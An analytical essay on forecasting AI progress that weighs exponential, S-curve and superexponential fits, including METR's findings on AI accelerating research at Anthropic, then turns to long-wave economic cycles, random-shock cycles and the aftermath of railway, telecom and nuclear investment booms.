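In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the Wharton forecast in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but argues that this is no reason to expect one to flatten now. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Solar power forecasters made a similar mistake, repeatedly predicting that yearly growth would soon stop.

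Airspeed records show how S-curves can follow one another. As Alexander understands it, the record rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last was the ramjet, which reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, so the record still stands. This is close to the process in the Wharton theorem, and it supports both sides, because the overall trend continued after several technologies had levelled off but eventually ended, for economic as well as physical reasons.

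Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. Someone who knows nothing about that should fall back on what he calls Lindy's Law, which says that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI to 2019, which gives another seven years. With the probability distribution he assumes, the chance that a trend of age *T* ends within the next *s* years is

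*s* / (*T* + *s*)

For *T* = 7 and *s* = 2, that is 2/9, or 22 per cent. Seven years is the median, though he calls it the average. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long trends.

The answer depends on when the trend began. Epoch AI's faster trend dates from September 2024, so it was less than two years old when Alexander wrote. Counting from then raises the chance of a change within two years from 22 to about 55 per cent. The rule also assumes that we observe the trend at a random point in its life, but people tend to start debating a trend once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. Finally, the rule estimates when a trend will change, but not whether it will then slow down or speed up.

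Alexander chose examples of forecasters who predicted flattening too early, so his examples don't establish how often such forecasts are wrong. They do show that "all exponentials end" is no substitute for an estimate of the ceiling. Alexander asks anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level to explain either what will stop it, using known inputs such as data centres and algorithms, or why the simple rule doesn't apply. The first request is reasonable, but the second relies too heavily on the rule, since AI forecasters do know something about those inputs.

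### AI 2027 and accelerating doublings

Other forecasters expect AI progress to speed up. The best-known such forecast is AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Its supporting forecast gave superexponential and exponential curves about 40 per cent probability each. In the superexponential version, the 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. This is a hyperbola in the growth family d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*^*p*, with *p* of about 1.15.

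The doubling times form a geometric series, and however many there are, they add up to less than

4.5 / 0.10 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date, within four years, whatever its starting value, even if models in 2025 could only handle tasks lasting a billionth of a second. The forecasters switched to another method before that point, so they did not predict an infinite horizon, but the example shows how much the 10 per cent figure matters. They originally treated the figure as exactly known. Critics objected to this and to the thin evidence for it.

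The forecasters' main argument was that each doubling of task length demands fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can do a one-month project may need to learn little more to do a two-month project, but may need to learn more to go from one day to two. A critic could reply that AI models learn from examples, which are scarcer for long projects. Fithian's results give the forecasters little support, because difficulty still rose steadily with the logarithm of time above 30 minutes. However, his tasks are barely long enough to test the argument.

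The forecast also sped up all its curves, including the exponential, to account for AI's help with research. Extended back in time, this adjustment implies that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI tools at only 3 to 30 per cent. A later version of the AI Futures model, from December 2025, still depends heavily on whether each doubling is easier than the last. If it isn't, the model predicts an automated coder in 2042.

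The 2025 data fit both the superexponential and an exponential with the same first doubling. Without the adjustment for AI's help, the superexponential gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 65 minutes nine months after its start, and the exponential gives 60. The best December result in Metavert's table was 66 minutes. In August some readers thought the data had already refuted the superexponential. In a discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter pointed out that GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, whereas a graph published with AI 2027 showed about four hours by the end of the year. The graph was far too high, but it was only an illustration and did not come from the forecast's own calculations.

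### Ord on labour and the length of each round

Ord examines a possible mechanism for shortening doublings, in which gains in efficiency let the same chips run more AI researchers. He draws on a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and co-authors. A formula in which doublings shorten by a fixed fraction does not explain why they shorten.

Ord calls this a labour explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. The model doesn't require a scale of intelligence, but it may understate what is possible, since AI researchers could also work on improving their own abilities.

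Even with continuous feedback, superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. Suppose each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *A*, because people learn a little from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to *A* · log *A*. This gives a double exponential, which is finite at every date.

Ord's point that growth stays finite unless rounds of research become arbitrarily short also applies to METR's series. The doubling time can shrink towards zero even if each round still takes six months, as long as the gains per round keep increasing. Shorter doubling times in the data would therefore be evidence of superexponential growth, but not of a curve that reaches infinity.

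### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looking for this feedback, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall estimate that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

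METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the 1.9 figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, which multiplied its speed by a further 1.6. Employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, a company speeds up by less than its staff do when other parts of the work hold them back.

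Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as causes of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Any of these might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae notes that METR also warned about the comparison itself, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

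The result depends on models that the public has not seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, concedes that public models alone could support a one-off jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. Three models from one company are weak evidence for a new trend, but they help explain how Anthropic's index could accelerate while Epoch AI's index of the whole frontier stayed close to its trend line.

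Another way to judge the acceleration is to calculate how fast algorithms would have to improve to produce it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together these increase "effective compute" about 11-fold a year. If index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and the amount of computing keeps growing at its old rate, a 1.9-fold acceleration would require algorithmic efficiency to grow about 26-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which would be extraordinary. Alternatively, Anthropic may have improved its models especially at the kinds of task the index measures, in which case the index overstates general progress.

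Epoch AI's findings give some reason to suspect that the second explanation is correct. It found that progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, has accelerated since reasoning models arrived. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct results, because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

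### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

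*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's figures to argue that the well-known forecasts greatly overestimate AI's ability to do real work. It finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implies.

Applied to the two groups of tasks, METR's formula gives a rough 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubles roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80 per cent figures are extrapolated from just two groups of tasks and could be well off, but they suggest that agents are succeeding at some longer tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. On these tasks the 50 per cent horizon is growing at close to the pace METR found, but it is far shorter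 than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Thorstad's objections to explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that feedback of this kind can produce an intelligence explosion. According to Harris's summary, *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that ideas get harder to find, that any part of the process that improves slowly can hold back the rest, and that money, energy and physics impose limits. Thorstad also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding.

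Those linear gains resemble the Epoch index, which rises in a straight line while effective compute grows exponentially. But a feedback loop can work even if intelligence grows slowly on such a scale. In Davidson's model, the loop depends on the number of AIs doing research, and halving the computing power each one needs doubles that number, even if none of them is smarter. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and ideas becoming harder to find still apply to this loop.

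Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was moderately more able than most people but could design something far more important than they could. Thorstad replies that one case shows only that the relationship can hold at one point, while an intelligence explosion needs it to hold over a long range. The same objection applies to METR's findings at Anthropic, which are evidence that AI sped up research during 2026. For growth to keep accelerating, each new generation of models must contribute enough to research to overcome the harder problems that remain.

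One reader replied in the comments on the summary that researchers can often work around bottlenecks. If data run short, they can look for algorithms that need less, or use more computing to generate new data. This makes any single bottleneck less likely to stop progress, but such workarounds do not help when several inputs become scarce together. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

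### What the data can distinguish

METR's graph has fewer independent observations than points. Of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used, 11 came from OpenAI and only three predate March 2023. Several are closely related, such as two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All attempted largely the same tasks, so a flaw in the tasks would affect every point. The Wharton two-part model has six adjustable numbers for the shape of progress alone, which is a lot for 15 points that are not fully independent.

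The data rule out linear growth of the horizon in hours, and they rule out the simple Wharton S-curve, because the horizon has already passed its ceiling. A single exponential since 2019 also looks doubtful, because the pace since 2024 has been about twice the long-run average by METR's estimates, and growth in Epoch AI's index has also sped up.

The measurements so far can't show whether progress moved to a faster exponential in 2024 or has been accelerating ever since. Suppose one time horizon doubles every four months, while another starts at the same rate but each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The two would take 17 months to differ by a factor of two, which is about the error in one good METR measurement. A ceiling far above present levels would be no easier to detect. Genewein and colleagues think growth could even be hyperbolic for a while before it flattens into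 an S-curve, and they consider the point at which it would flatten unknown.

Better measurements will help more than additional models of the same kind. Testing AI on tasks that take people weeks would show whether the time horizon is still rising at the old pace, and including tasks that depend on judgment would show whether the gains extend beyond work that a computer can check. To tell whether AI is speeding up its own development, researchers would also need to know how much algorithms improved for a given amount of computing and human effort, and whether that rate rose again with the next generation of AI. METR found the clearest acceleration at Anthropic, but outsiders have little of this evidence about the company because of its redactions.

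## Long waves, and cycles that chance can produce

None of the curves fitted to AI progress contains a cycle. If technology advanced in regular waves, a forecaster could predict the date of the next slump from the date of the last one, which no growth curve allows. The best-known of the proposed waves last about fifty years.

### Kondratiev's waves and Schumpeter's explanation

Nikolai Kondratiev, a Russian economist of the 1920s, found long waves in prices, interest rates, foreign trade and the output of coal and pig iron, mainly in England, France and the United States. *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010) lists his dates for two complete waves and the upswing of a third. The first wave rose from about 1790 to the 1810s and fell until the late 1840s. The second rose until the early 1870s and fell until the early 1890s, and the third rose until some point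 between 1914 and 1920. Output usually kept growing during the downswings, but more slowly.

Kondratiev's strongest evidence for long waves was in prices, but the price wave disappeared after the Second World War. His evidence on output depended more on his method. He fitted a long-term trend to each series and smoothed the deviations with moving averages, which replace each year's value with the average of the years around it. He used a log-parabola as the trend for English lead production and often used cubic curves for other series. Critics objected that he never explained what these trends stood for. Silverberg (2003) points out in *Long Waves* that someone who is free to choose the trend can produce almost any long cycle.

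Kondratiev noticed that many important inventions appeared during downswings and came into wide use in the next upswing. In *Business Cycles* (1939), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that innovation caused the waves. An entrepreneur who succeeds with a radical innovation earns high profits for a while. Many imitators then follow, and the new industry grows fast enough to lift the rest of the economy. Eventually competition erodes the profits, investment slows and the downswing begins.

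According to *Cycles in basic innovations* (De Groot and Franses, 2005), Simon Kuznets objected in 1940 that Schumpeter had not shown that the waves existed outside prices or that radical innovations came in clusters, and had not explained why they should. In partial reply, Silverberg argues that Schumpeter never claimed that unrelated breakthroughs arrive together every fifty years. One sufficiently radical innovation could start a wave, and the wave's length would depend on the innovation and on how industry and finance responded. This reading makes Schumpeter's theory more believable but removes the fixed period that would have made it useful for forecasting.

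### Perez on installation and deployment

In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Carlota Perez divides the spread of each technological revolution into an installation period and a deployment period, with a financial crash and a time of adjustment between them.

Installation begins when a cheap new technology appears while older industries are running out of profitable ways to expand. Investors with idle money back the new firms, and some early profits are very high. Investment then grows faster than the supply of sound projects. Firms build too much of the new infrastructure, and share prices rise far beyond what earnings can justify, then crash.

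The crash shifts control from financiers to industrial firms and creates pressure for new regulation. Perez had argued since 1983 that laws, working practices and management habits adapt to a new technology late and in jumps. Once they have adapted, deployment can begin. The infrastructure is already there, and the technology spreads through the whole economy during two or three decades of fairly stable investment. Eventually markets fill up and profits fall, so investors again have idle money and look for something new.

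| Surge | Event that opens it | Crash and adjustment begin |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised industry | Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, 1771 | 1793 |
| Steam and railways | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | 1848 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh, 1875 | 1893 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | 1929 |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | 2001 |

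In this account, surges recur because the end of one supplies the money for the next, but the intervals between them need not be regular. The opening events are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart, and the crashes are 55, 45, 36 and 72 years apart. Someone in 1930 who averaged the first three intervals between crashes would have expected the next crash around 1974.

Perez does not claim that her surges appear as regular waves in total output, so a statistical test of output cannot refute her theory. But she had only five cases, and she chose their opening events knowing what followed. Her dates also fit poorly with those of Kondratiev's followers. The dates Korotayev and Tsirel collect put the fifth wave's upswing from some time between 1984 and 1991 until about 2008, so the crash that Perez treats as the turning point falls in the middle of it.

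### Waves from random numbers

The statistical case against long waves started at the institute where Kondratiev worked. Eugen Slutsky joined it in 1926, according to the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought. He published an experiment a year later. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky* describes how he took random numbers, applied the kind of calculation economists used to find trends, and got waves that looked just like business cycles. An English version appeared in 1937 as *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*.

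The first twenty decimals of π can stand in for random numbers, since they have no economic cause and anyone can check them:

1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 9, 3, 2, 3, 8, 4, 6

Let each digit be one year's luck, and suppose that business conditions depend on the total luck of the past five years. From year 5 onwards the totals are

20, 21, 23, 27, 25, 21, 27, 30, 32, 38, 36, 30, 24, 25, 20, 23

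Conditions improve from 21 in year 10 to 38 in year 14, then fall to 20 by year 19. A historian could easily find causes for this boom and bust.

The totals form waves because neighbouring ones share four of their five digits. If the digits are truly random, the correlation between one year's total and the next is 0.8. Totals five years apart share no digits and have a correlation of zero. So a high total this year is a good reason to expect a high one next year, but it doesn't help predict when the next boom will come.

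The spacing of the waves depends on how the shocks are summed. If the shocks are normally distributed, the peaks of a running five-year total are four years apart on average. Summing those totals over five years again raises the average to about eight. Silverberg thinks that Brian Berry, who wrote a 1991 book on long waves, made the mistake of smoothing his data repeatedly.

Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, distinguishes a "real" reading of Slutsky from a "statistical" one. On the real reading, shocks accumulate in the economy itself. A lucky harvest or an invention affects investment for years, so people live through actual booms and slumps, though these have no fixed period. On the statistical reading, the waves appear only on the graph, because the economist smoothed the data.

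Removing a trend can also create a false cycle. Nelson and Kang (1981) showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that subtracting a fitted straight line from a random walk leaves a remainder that looks strongly cyclical, with a main period about 0.83 times the length of the record. Sixty years of data would therefore give a "fifty-year wave", and 120 years of the same random walk would give a wave of about a hundred years. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, they add that the straight line seems to explain about 44 per cent of the variation even when the random walk has no trend.

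Removing a straight-line trend from Kondratiev's records, which covered up to about 130 years, would tend to leave a false wave much longer than fifty years. But he often used more flexible trends, which follow the longest swings and leave shorter ones, so the finding is still a serious problem for his method.

### What a real cycle must show

A rise and fall on a graph is therefore weak evidence of a cycle, even if it happens two or three times. The usual stronger test is spectral analysis, which breaks a series into sine waves of different periods and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. A real cycle should produce a peak at its own period. But in most economic series, the variation declines smoothly from the slowest waves to the fastest, with no clear peaks. Any short record will have some bumps along that slope by chance.

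Silverberg would take a peak seriously only if it stood out by a factor of ten or more and survived different ways of removing the trend. It should also recur in other data and other periods. Schumpeter knew of a 1934 analysis of American business that failed this requirement, because its peaks moved when different years were included. A cycle meant for forecasting should also let forecasters date a turning point before it happens.

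A fifty-year cycle is hard to test for. Silverberg puts the minimum at 100 to 200 years of yearly data, and few economic records are that long.

### The test on world output

Korotayev and Tsirel ran the most direct test, on yearly growth rates of world output from 1871 to 2007. Using growth rates avoids the problem that Nelson and Kang found, because it doesn't require choosing a trend line. Korotayev and Tsirel found a wave of 52 to 53 years, but it accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation and was not statistically significant. A wave of 13 to 15 years was stronger, but it came mostly from the spacing of the two world wars and the Great Depression.

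Korotayev and Tsirel then removed the most turbulent years. Replacing growth during and just after the world wars with averages made little difference. But when they replaced every year from 1914 to 1946 with a constant, the long wave and a 17-year wave together accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation. Chance alone would produce a long wave that strong in 6 or 7 per cent of cases. They then treated the 17-year wave as part of the long one, because three of its periods fit almost exactly into 52 years, and this lowered that probability to between 4 and 5 per cent. They concluded that they had some grounds for believing in the long wave.

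The result depends heavily on their removal of 33 years, about a quarter of the record. They had a reason, since wars can hide a pattern. But Kondratiev counted wars among the things his theory explained, and the removed years include most or all of the third wave's downswing. This leaves 43 years before the gap and 61 after it, neither long enough for two full waves. The whole record contains only 2.6 waves. They also decided to combine the two waves after seeing the peaks, and the reported probability doesn't account for this choice.

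They also compared average growth in the upswings and downswings:

| Phase | Years | Average yearly growth (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Second downswing | 1876–1894 | 1.7 |
| Third upswing | 1895–1913 | 2.6 |
| Third downswing | 1914–1946 | 1.5 |
| Fourth upswing | 1947–1973 | 4.8 |
| Fourth downswing | 1974–1991 | 3.1 |
| Fifth upswing | 1992–2007 | 3.5 |

Growth alternates as the theory predicts, and it still does in a second version of the dates, where the third upswing lasts until 1929 and the fourth downswing ends in 1983. This is weak evidence for the theory, because researchers chose the boundaries by looking at when growth changed. Almost any uneven series will alternate if the boundaries are placed at its turning points. The end of an upswing can also move by 16 years without damaging the theory, which suggests that the dates constrain it very little.

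The forecasts were just as flexible. Korotayev and Tsirel extended their fitted wave and got an upswing that began in 2011 or 2012 and peaked between 2018 and 2020. They also considered the possibility that the 2008 crisis had begun a long downswing, and said they could not yet decide between the two. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* places its decade of publication in the expansion half of the fifth wave. The Covid-19 pandemic then caused world output to fall in 2020. A supporter of either dating could treat the pandemic as an outside shock, as Korotayev and Tsirel had treated the years from 1914 to 1946.

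Others have had similar trouble. Thomas Kuczynski, who found a 60-year wave in 1978, admitted it might be random. Rainer Metz reported long waves in European and world output in 1992 and later withdrew the finding. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, still find the wave in world growth, but say developing countries now produce it instead of rich ones. That may be true, but it revises the theory after the data came in.

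### Whether innovations come in clusters

A more direct test of the innovation theory is to count innovations. Even if they arrived independently of one another, in what statisticians call a Poisson process, they would be unevenly spread. At an average of two a year, about one year in seven would have none and another one in seven would have four or more. A list of innovations shows clustering only if it is more uneven than that.

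In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) merged two earlier lists of basic innovations, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. They fitted a Poisson process whose average rate could change over time, since later years have many more entries. A model that allowed extra unevenness fitted significantly better, so innovations cluster more than chance arrivals around a changing average would.

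But the clusters were irregular. Silverberg and Verspagen found no fixed spacing between them, and no sign that many innovations in one year led to more in the next. The data supported only the weakest form of clustering they had defined. From this result, a forecaster can expect some periods with many innovations and some with few, but can't predict when they will occur.

De Groot and Franses used the same list for 1764 to 1976 and reached the opposite conclusion, reporting cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They had tried 66 cycle lengths and kept the five that fitted best, and some of the 66 would fit well by chance. Even so, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not significant. Their model also left out the extra unevenness that Silverberg and Verspagen had found, which makes the remaining cycles look more certain than they are. The link to the long wave also reversed, with innovations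 scarce at the wave's low points until about 1850 but most common there from 1883. De Groot and Franses accept that two waves per century are too few to know which pattern would continue.

The list weakens both studies because experts decided what counted as a basic innovation, many dates are open to dispute, and every entry counts the same whatever its effect on the economy. Schumpeter and Perez also cared more about how a technology spreads than about when it first appears. Silverberg describes earlier work with Lehnert in which innovation counts predicted productivity growth only 20 to 30 years later.

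Some of the better evidence for long waves comes from S-curves fitted to the adoption of transport and energy systems. Their midpoints are about fifty years apart, which Silverberg calls surprisingly regular. Other technologies spread faster and at less regular intervals. No one has explained why new infrastructure should replace old every fifty years, and the pattern is based on only a few cases.

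Long swings can arise without clusters of innovations. In simulations by Silverberg and Lehnert, innovations arrived at random at a constant average rate, and firms invested most in the technologies that earned the highest profits. Output developed large swings of 40 to 60 years, though never at regular intervals. Each innovation set off a long investment process, so random events produced slow waves, much as they did in Slutsky's sums.

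### A model that needs no outside shocks

Booms and busts can also arise without any chance at all. Roman and Bertolotti (2025), in *Toward a new AI winter*, built a model of this kind. (An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding and interest in AI.) For a single technology, supply is *x*, unmet demand is *y* and investment is *z*:

d*x*/d*t* = *b* · *z* − *d* · *x*

d*y*/d*t* = *r* · *y* · (1 − *y*/*u*) − α · *x* · *y*

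d*z*/d*t* = α · *x* · *y* − *c* · *z*

In the first equation, supply grows with investment and shrinks as products wear out or leave the market. In the second, sales reduce demand, which otherwise recovers towards a ceiling *u*, the capacity of the market. Sales are proportional to both supply and demand, just as the number of animals caught depends on both predators and prey. In the last equation, sales generate new investment, which otherwise declines.

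When demand is high and supply is low, early sales attract investment, but the investment takes time to become supply. This delay drives a cycle. By the time supply is plentiful, it has used up much of the demand, so sales drop, investment falls sharply and supply shrinks. The smaller supply lets demand recover, and the process starts again.

Whether the cycle continues depends on α, which Roman and Bertolotti call the investment rate. With their numbers, supply dies out if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and 0.005, the swings shrink until the market settles down. Above 0.005, the swings go on forever at a regular pace.

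Roman and Bertolotti then linked ten technologies, each connected to about five others. The capacity *u* of each market, previously fixed, now grew when demand for related technologies was high compared with demand for its own technology. The diffusion rate σ set the strength of this effect. With α at 0.001, the markets settled down when σ was also 0.001, but went through irregular booms and busts when σ was 0.005. Raising α could also cause booms and busts, and the threshold for α was lower than with one technology alone. It was lower still in networks where a few technologies had most of the connections.

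In this region the model is chaotic, meaning it follows exact rules but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Roman and Bertolotti ran it twice with slightly different initial demand, and the gap between the runs grew by roughly 0.1 per cent per unit of time, so an error doubles about every 690 units. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting point would extend a useful forecast by only about 2,300 units. The units do not correspond to any number of years, so these figures cannot be converted into a forecasting limit for a real market.

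Booms and busts tended to grow larger until demand collapsed to zero. Market capacity kept growing throughout the chaotic phase, but capacity cannot fall under the model's assumptions, so its growth is not evidence that a technology's potential survives a bust.

Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's numbers to illustrate its behaviour and did not fit it to data on AI or anything else. They compared the simulations with 6.1 million transactions in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), tradable digital certificates of ownership, between 2017 and 2021. The rises and collapses look similar. But Slutsky's random sums also looked like real business cycles, so this resemblance is weak support for the mechanism.

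It is also hard to place AI in the model. The parameter α sets both how quickly supply satisfies demand and how strongly sales attract investment, so no figure for spending on data centres can be compared with the threshold. Roman and Bertolotti call a new AI winter plausible but not inevitable, and its timing and severity uncertain.

The single-technology version is easier to doubt because it produces a regular cycle. Silverberg makes this point about a 1970s model by Jay Forrester in which capital-goods makers keep ordering equipment from one another. He argues that if the economy contained such a regular mechanism, economists could not have missed it in the data. Chaotic swings are spread over many cycle lengths, so no single length would stand out as clearly. Random shocks that fade slowly look much the same, and economic records are too short to distinguish them from chaos.

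For a forecaster, the difference matters less than what the two cases have in common. In both, overbuilding can make a bust likely, but the dates of earlier busts do little to help time it. Comparing capacity with sales is more informative. In American telecommunications in 1999, for example, someone who compared the growth of capacity with that of demand would have had good reason to expect a bust, but no way to know when it would begin.

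## What followed past technology investment booms

Earlier busts show what happened to technologies after their investors lost money, though they are little help in predicting when the next one will come. The table covers three booms that ended in a crash, and American nuclear power, where utilities stopped ordering new plants. Most of the figures are rounded.

| Boom | Money after the peak | Technology after the peak |
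|---|---|---|
| British railways (shares peaked in 1845) | Shares fell 64 per cent by the end of 1849 | Miles open: 2,500 in 1845, 6,000 in 1850, 9,000 in 1860 |
| American railroads (panic in 1873) | More than 100 railroads went bankrupt | Miles open: 70,000 in 1873, 79,000 in 1877, 121,000 in 1883 |
| Telecoms and the internet (shares peaked in 2000) | The Nasdaq share index fell 77 per cent by September 2002 and regained its peak in 2015 | US backbone traffic: four times its 2000 level in 2002, about a hundred times in 2010 |
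| American nuclear power (orders peaked in 1973) | Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978 | Electricity from reactors: about seven times its 1973 level in 1990 |

### British railways in the 1840s

Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, as falling interest rates made government bonds less attractive, according to the wiki article *Railway Mania (1840s Britain)*. Each new line needed an Act of Parliament. In 1846 Parliament passed 263 such Acts, authorising 9,500 miles of line, almost four times the length of the network open a year earlier. Companies never built many of these lines.

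The network still more than doubled within five years of the peak in share prices. Much of that growth came from lines that companies had already planned and partly paid for, so it is weak evidence that the crash did no harm. The 1850s are a better test. Companies opened another 3,000 miles of line, and passenger journeys roughly doubled, from about 70 million in 1850 to about 150 million in 1860.

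Shareholders lost money because they relied on forecasts that were too optimistic about both costs and revenues. In 1845, a mile of railway cost about £35,000 to build and brought in £3,470 a year before running expenses, or 10 per cent of its cost. By 1850, annual revenue per mile had fallen to about £2,000. Total revenue had grown, but the network had more than doubled in length. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview, the financial historian Edward Chancellor says that the railways were never quite as profitable again as in their early years, though anyone who bought the shares in 1850 did perfectly well.

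### American railroads after 1873

Borrowed money largely financed the American railroad boom. According to EconoFact, the railroads eventually offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy. Jay Cooke's bank, which was selling bonds for the Northern Pacific line, failed in September 1873. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, blames that failure for more than a hundred railroad bankruptcies and a five-year depression.

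The bust slowed the spread of railroads. Companies laid about 7,000 miles of new line a year at the height of the boom, but fewer than 2,000 in 1875. The network grew by about 11 per cent a year in the five years before the panic of 1873 and by 3 per cent a year in the four years after. Building then recovered and set a record of more than 11,000 miles in 1882. Over the decade from 1873, the network grew by more than 70 per cent.

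The railroads also got better. Steel rails, which could carry heavier trains, were replacing iron ones, and freight charges on the main eastern lines fell faster than prices in general. Even when bondholders and shareholders lost most of their money, a bankrupt railroad usually kept its trains running under a receiver, a court-appointed manager who ran the business while creditors settled their claims.

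The recovery led to another bust. Swedroe says in *Risks to AI Capex from Overestimating Demand* that overbuilding also contributed to the panic of 1893, when a large share of American railroad mileage went into receivership. The country had 30,000 miles of track in 1860 and about 200,000 by 1900. Investors were right to expect railroads to transform the economy, but two generations of them paid for lines that could not earn enough to cover the debt.

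### Telecoms and the internet after 2000

Investment in information technology rose from 3 per cent of American output in 1995 to nearly 5 per cent at its peak, according to Ahamed (2026). Telecom companies issued about 15 per cent of new high-yield bonds (loans to riskier borrowers at higher interest) in 1997 and nearly half by 2000.

Some of the demand for equipment also depended on suppliers helping their customers pay for it, an arrangement known as vendor financing. Onwurah (2026), in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, recalls working as an engineer for one such supplier, a network equipment company that went under in the crash. Vendor financing made sales look healthy for as long as customers could repay. When they couldn't, the supplier lost both the loan and the next order. The network operators Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, and the equipment makers Nortel and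 Lucent lost about 99 per cent of their share value.

The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell from 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,185 in September 2002. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until January 2018, according to *Bubbles and Crashes*. Even an investor who was right about the internet would have waited almost 18 years to break even after buying the index at its peak, not counting dividends.

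Odlyzko's figures show that internet traffic kept doubling each year for at least two years after the crash began. It then grew by about 50 per cent a year until 2010. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3 per cent in 2000 to about two-thirds ten years later. Dowd writes in *Investment Bubbles Are A Feature Of Capitalism, Not A Bug* that bandwidth prices fell sharply after the bust.

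The amount of data that commercial equipment could send down a single fibre grew extremely fast in the 1990s, but much more slowly after about 2002. Traffic figures alone do not show this slowdown. Engineers were getting closer to physical limits, and operators with idle fibre had little reason to pay for better equipment. Nortel and Lucent had also cut their research heavily. These causes are hard to separate, so the slowdown is not clear evidence of what a loss of funding does.

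### Why American nuclear construction stalled

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year. After 1978 they ordered none for about three decades.

One reason was that demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had planned. They had expected it to grow by about 7 per cent a year, which would almost double it in a decade. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to between 2 and 3 per cent a year, which adds only about 30 per cent in a decade, so many of the plants on order were not needed.

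Another factor was the rising cost of building nuclear plants. Regulators tightened safety rules during construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so builders often had to redesign or replace completed work. Projects that might once have taken six years took twelve or more, at a time of high interest rates. At 10 per cent interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of a project grows to a debt of $1.77 after six years and $3.14 after twelve. Analysts still disagree about how much of the increase was due to regulation and how much to poor management and the lack of a standard design.

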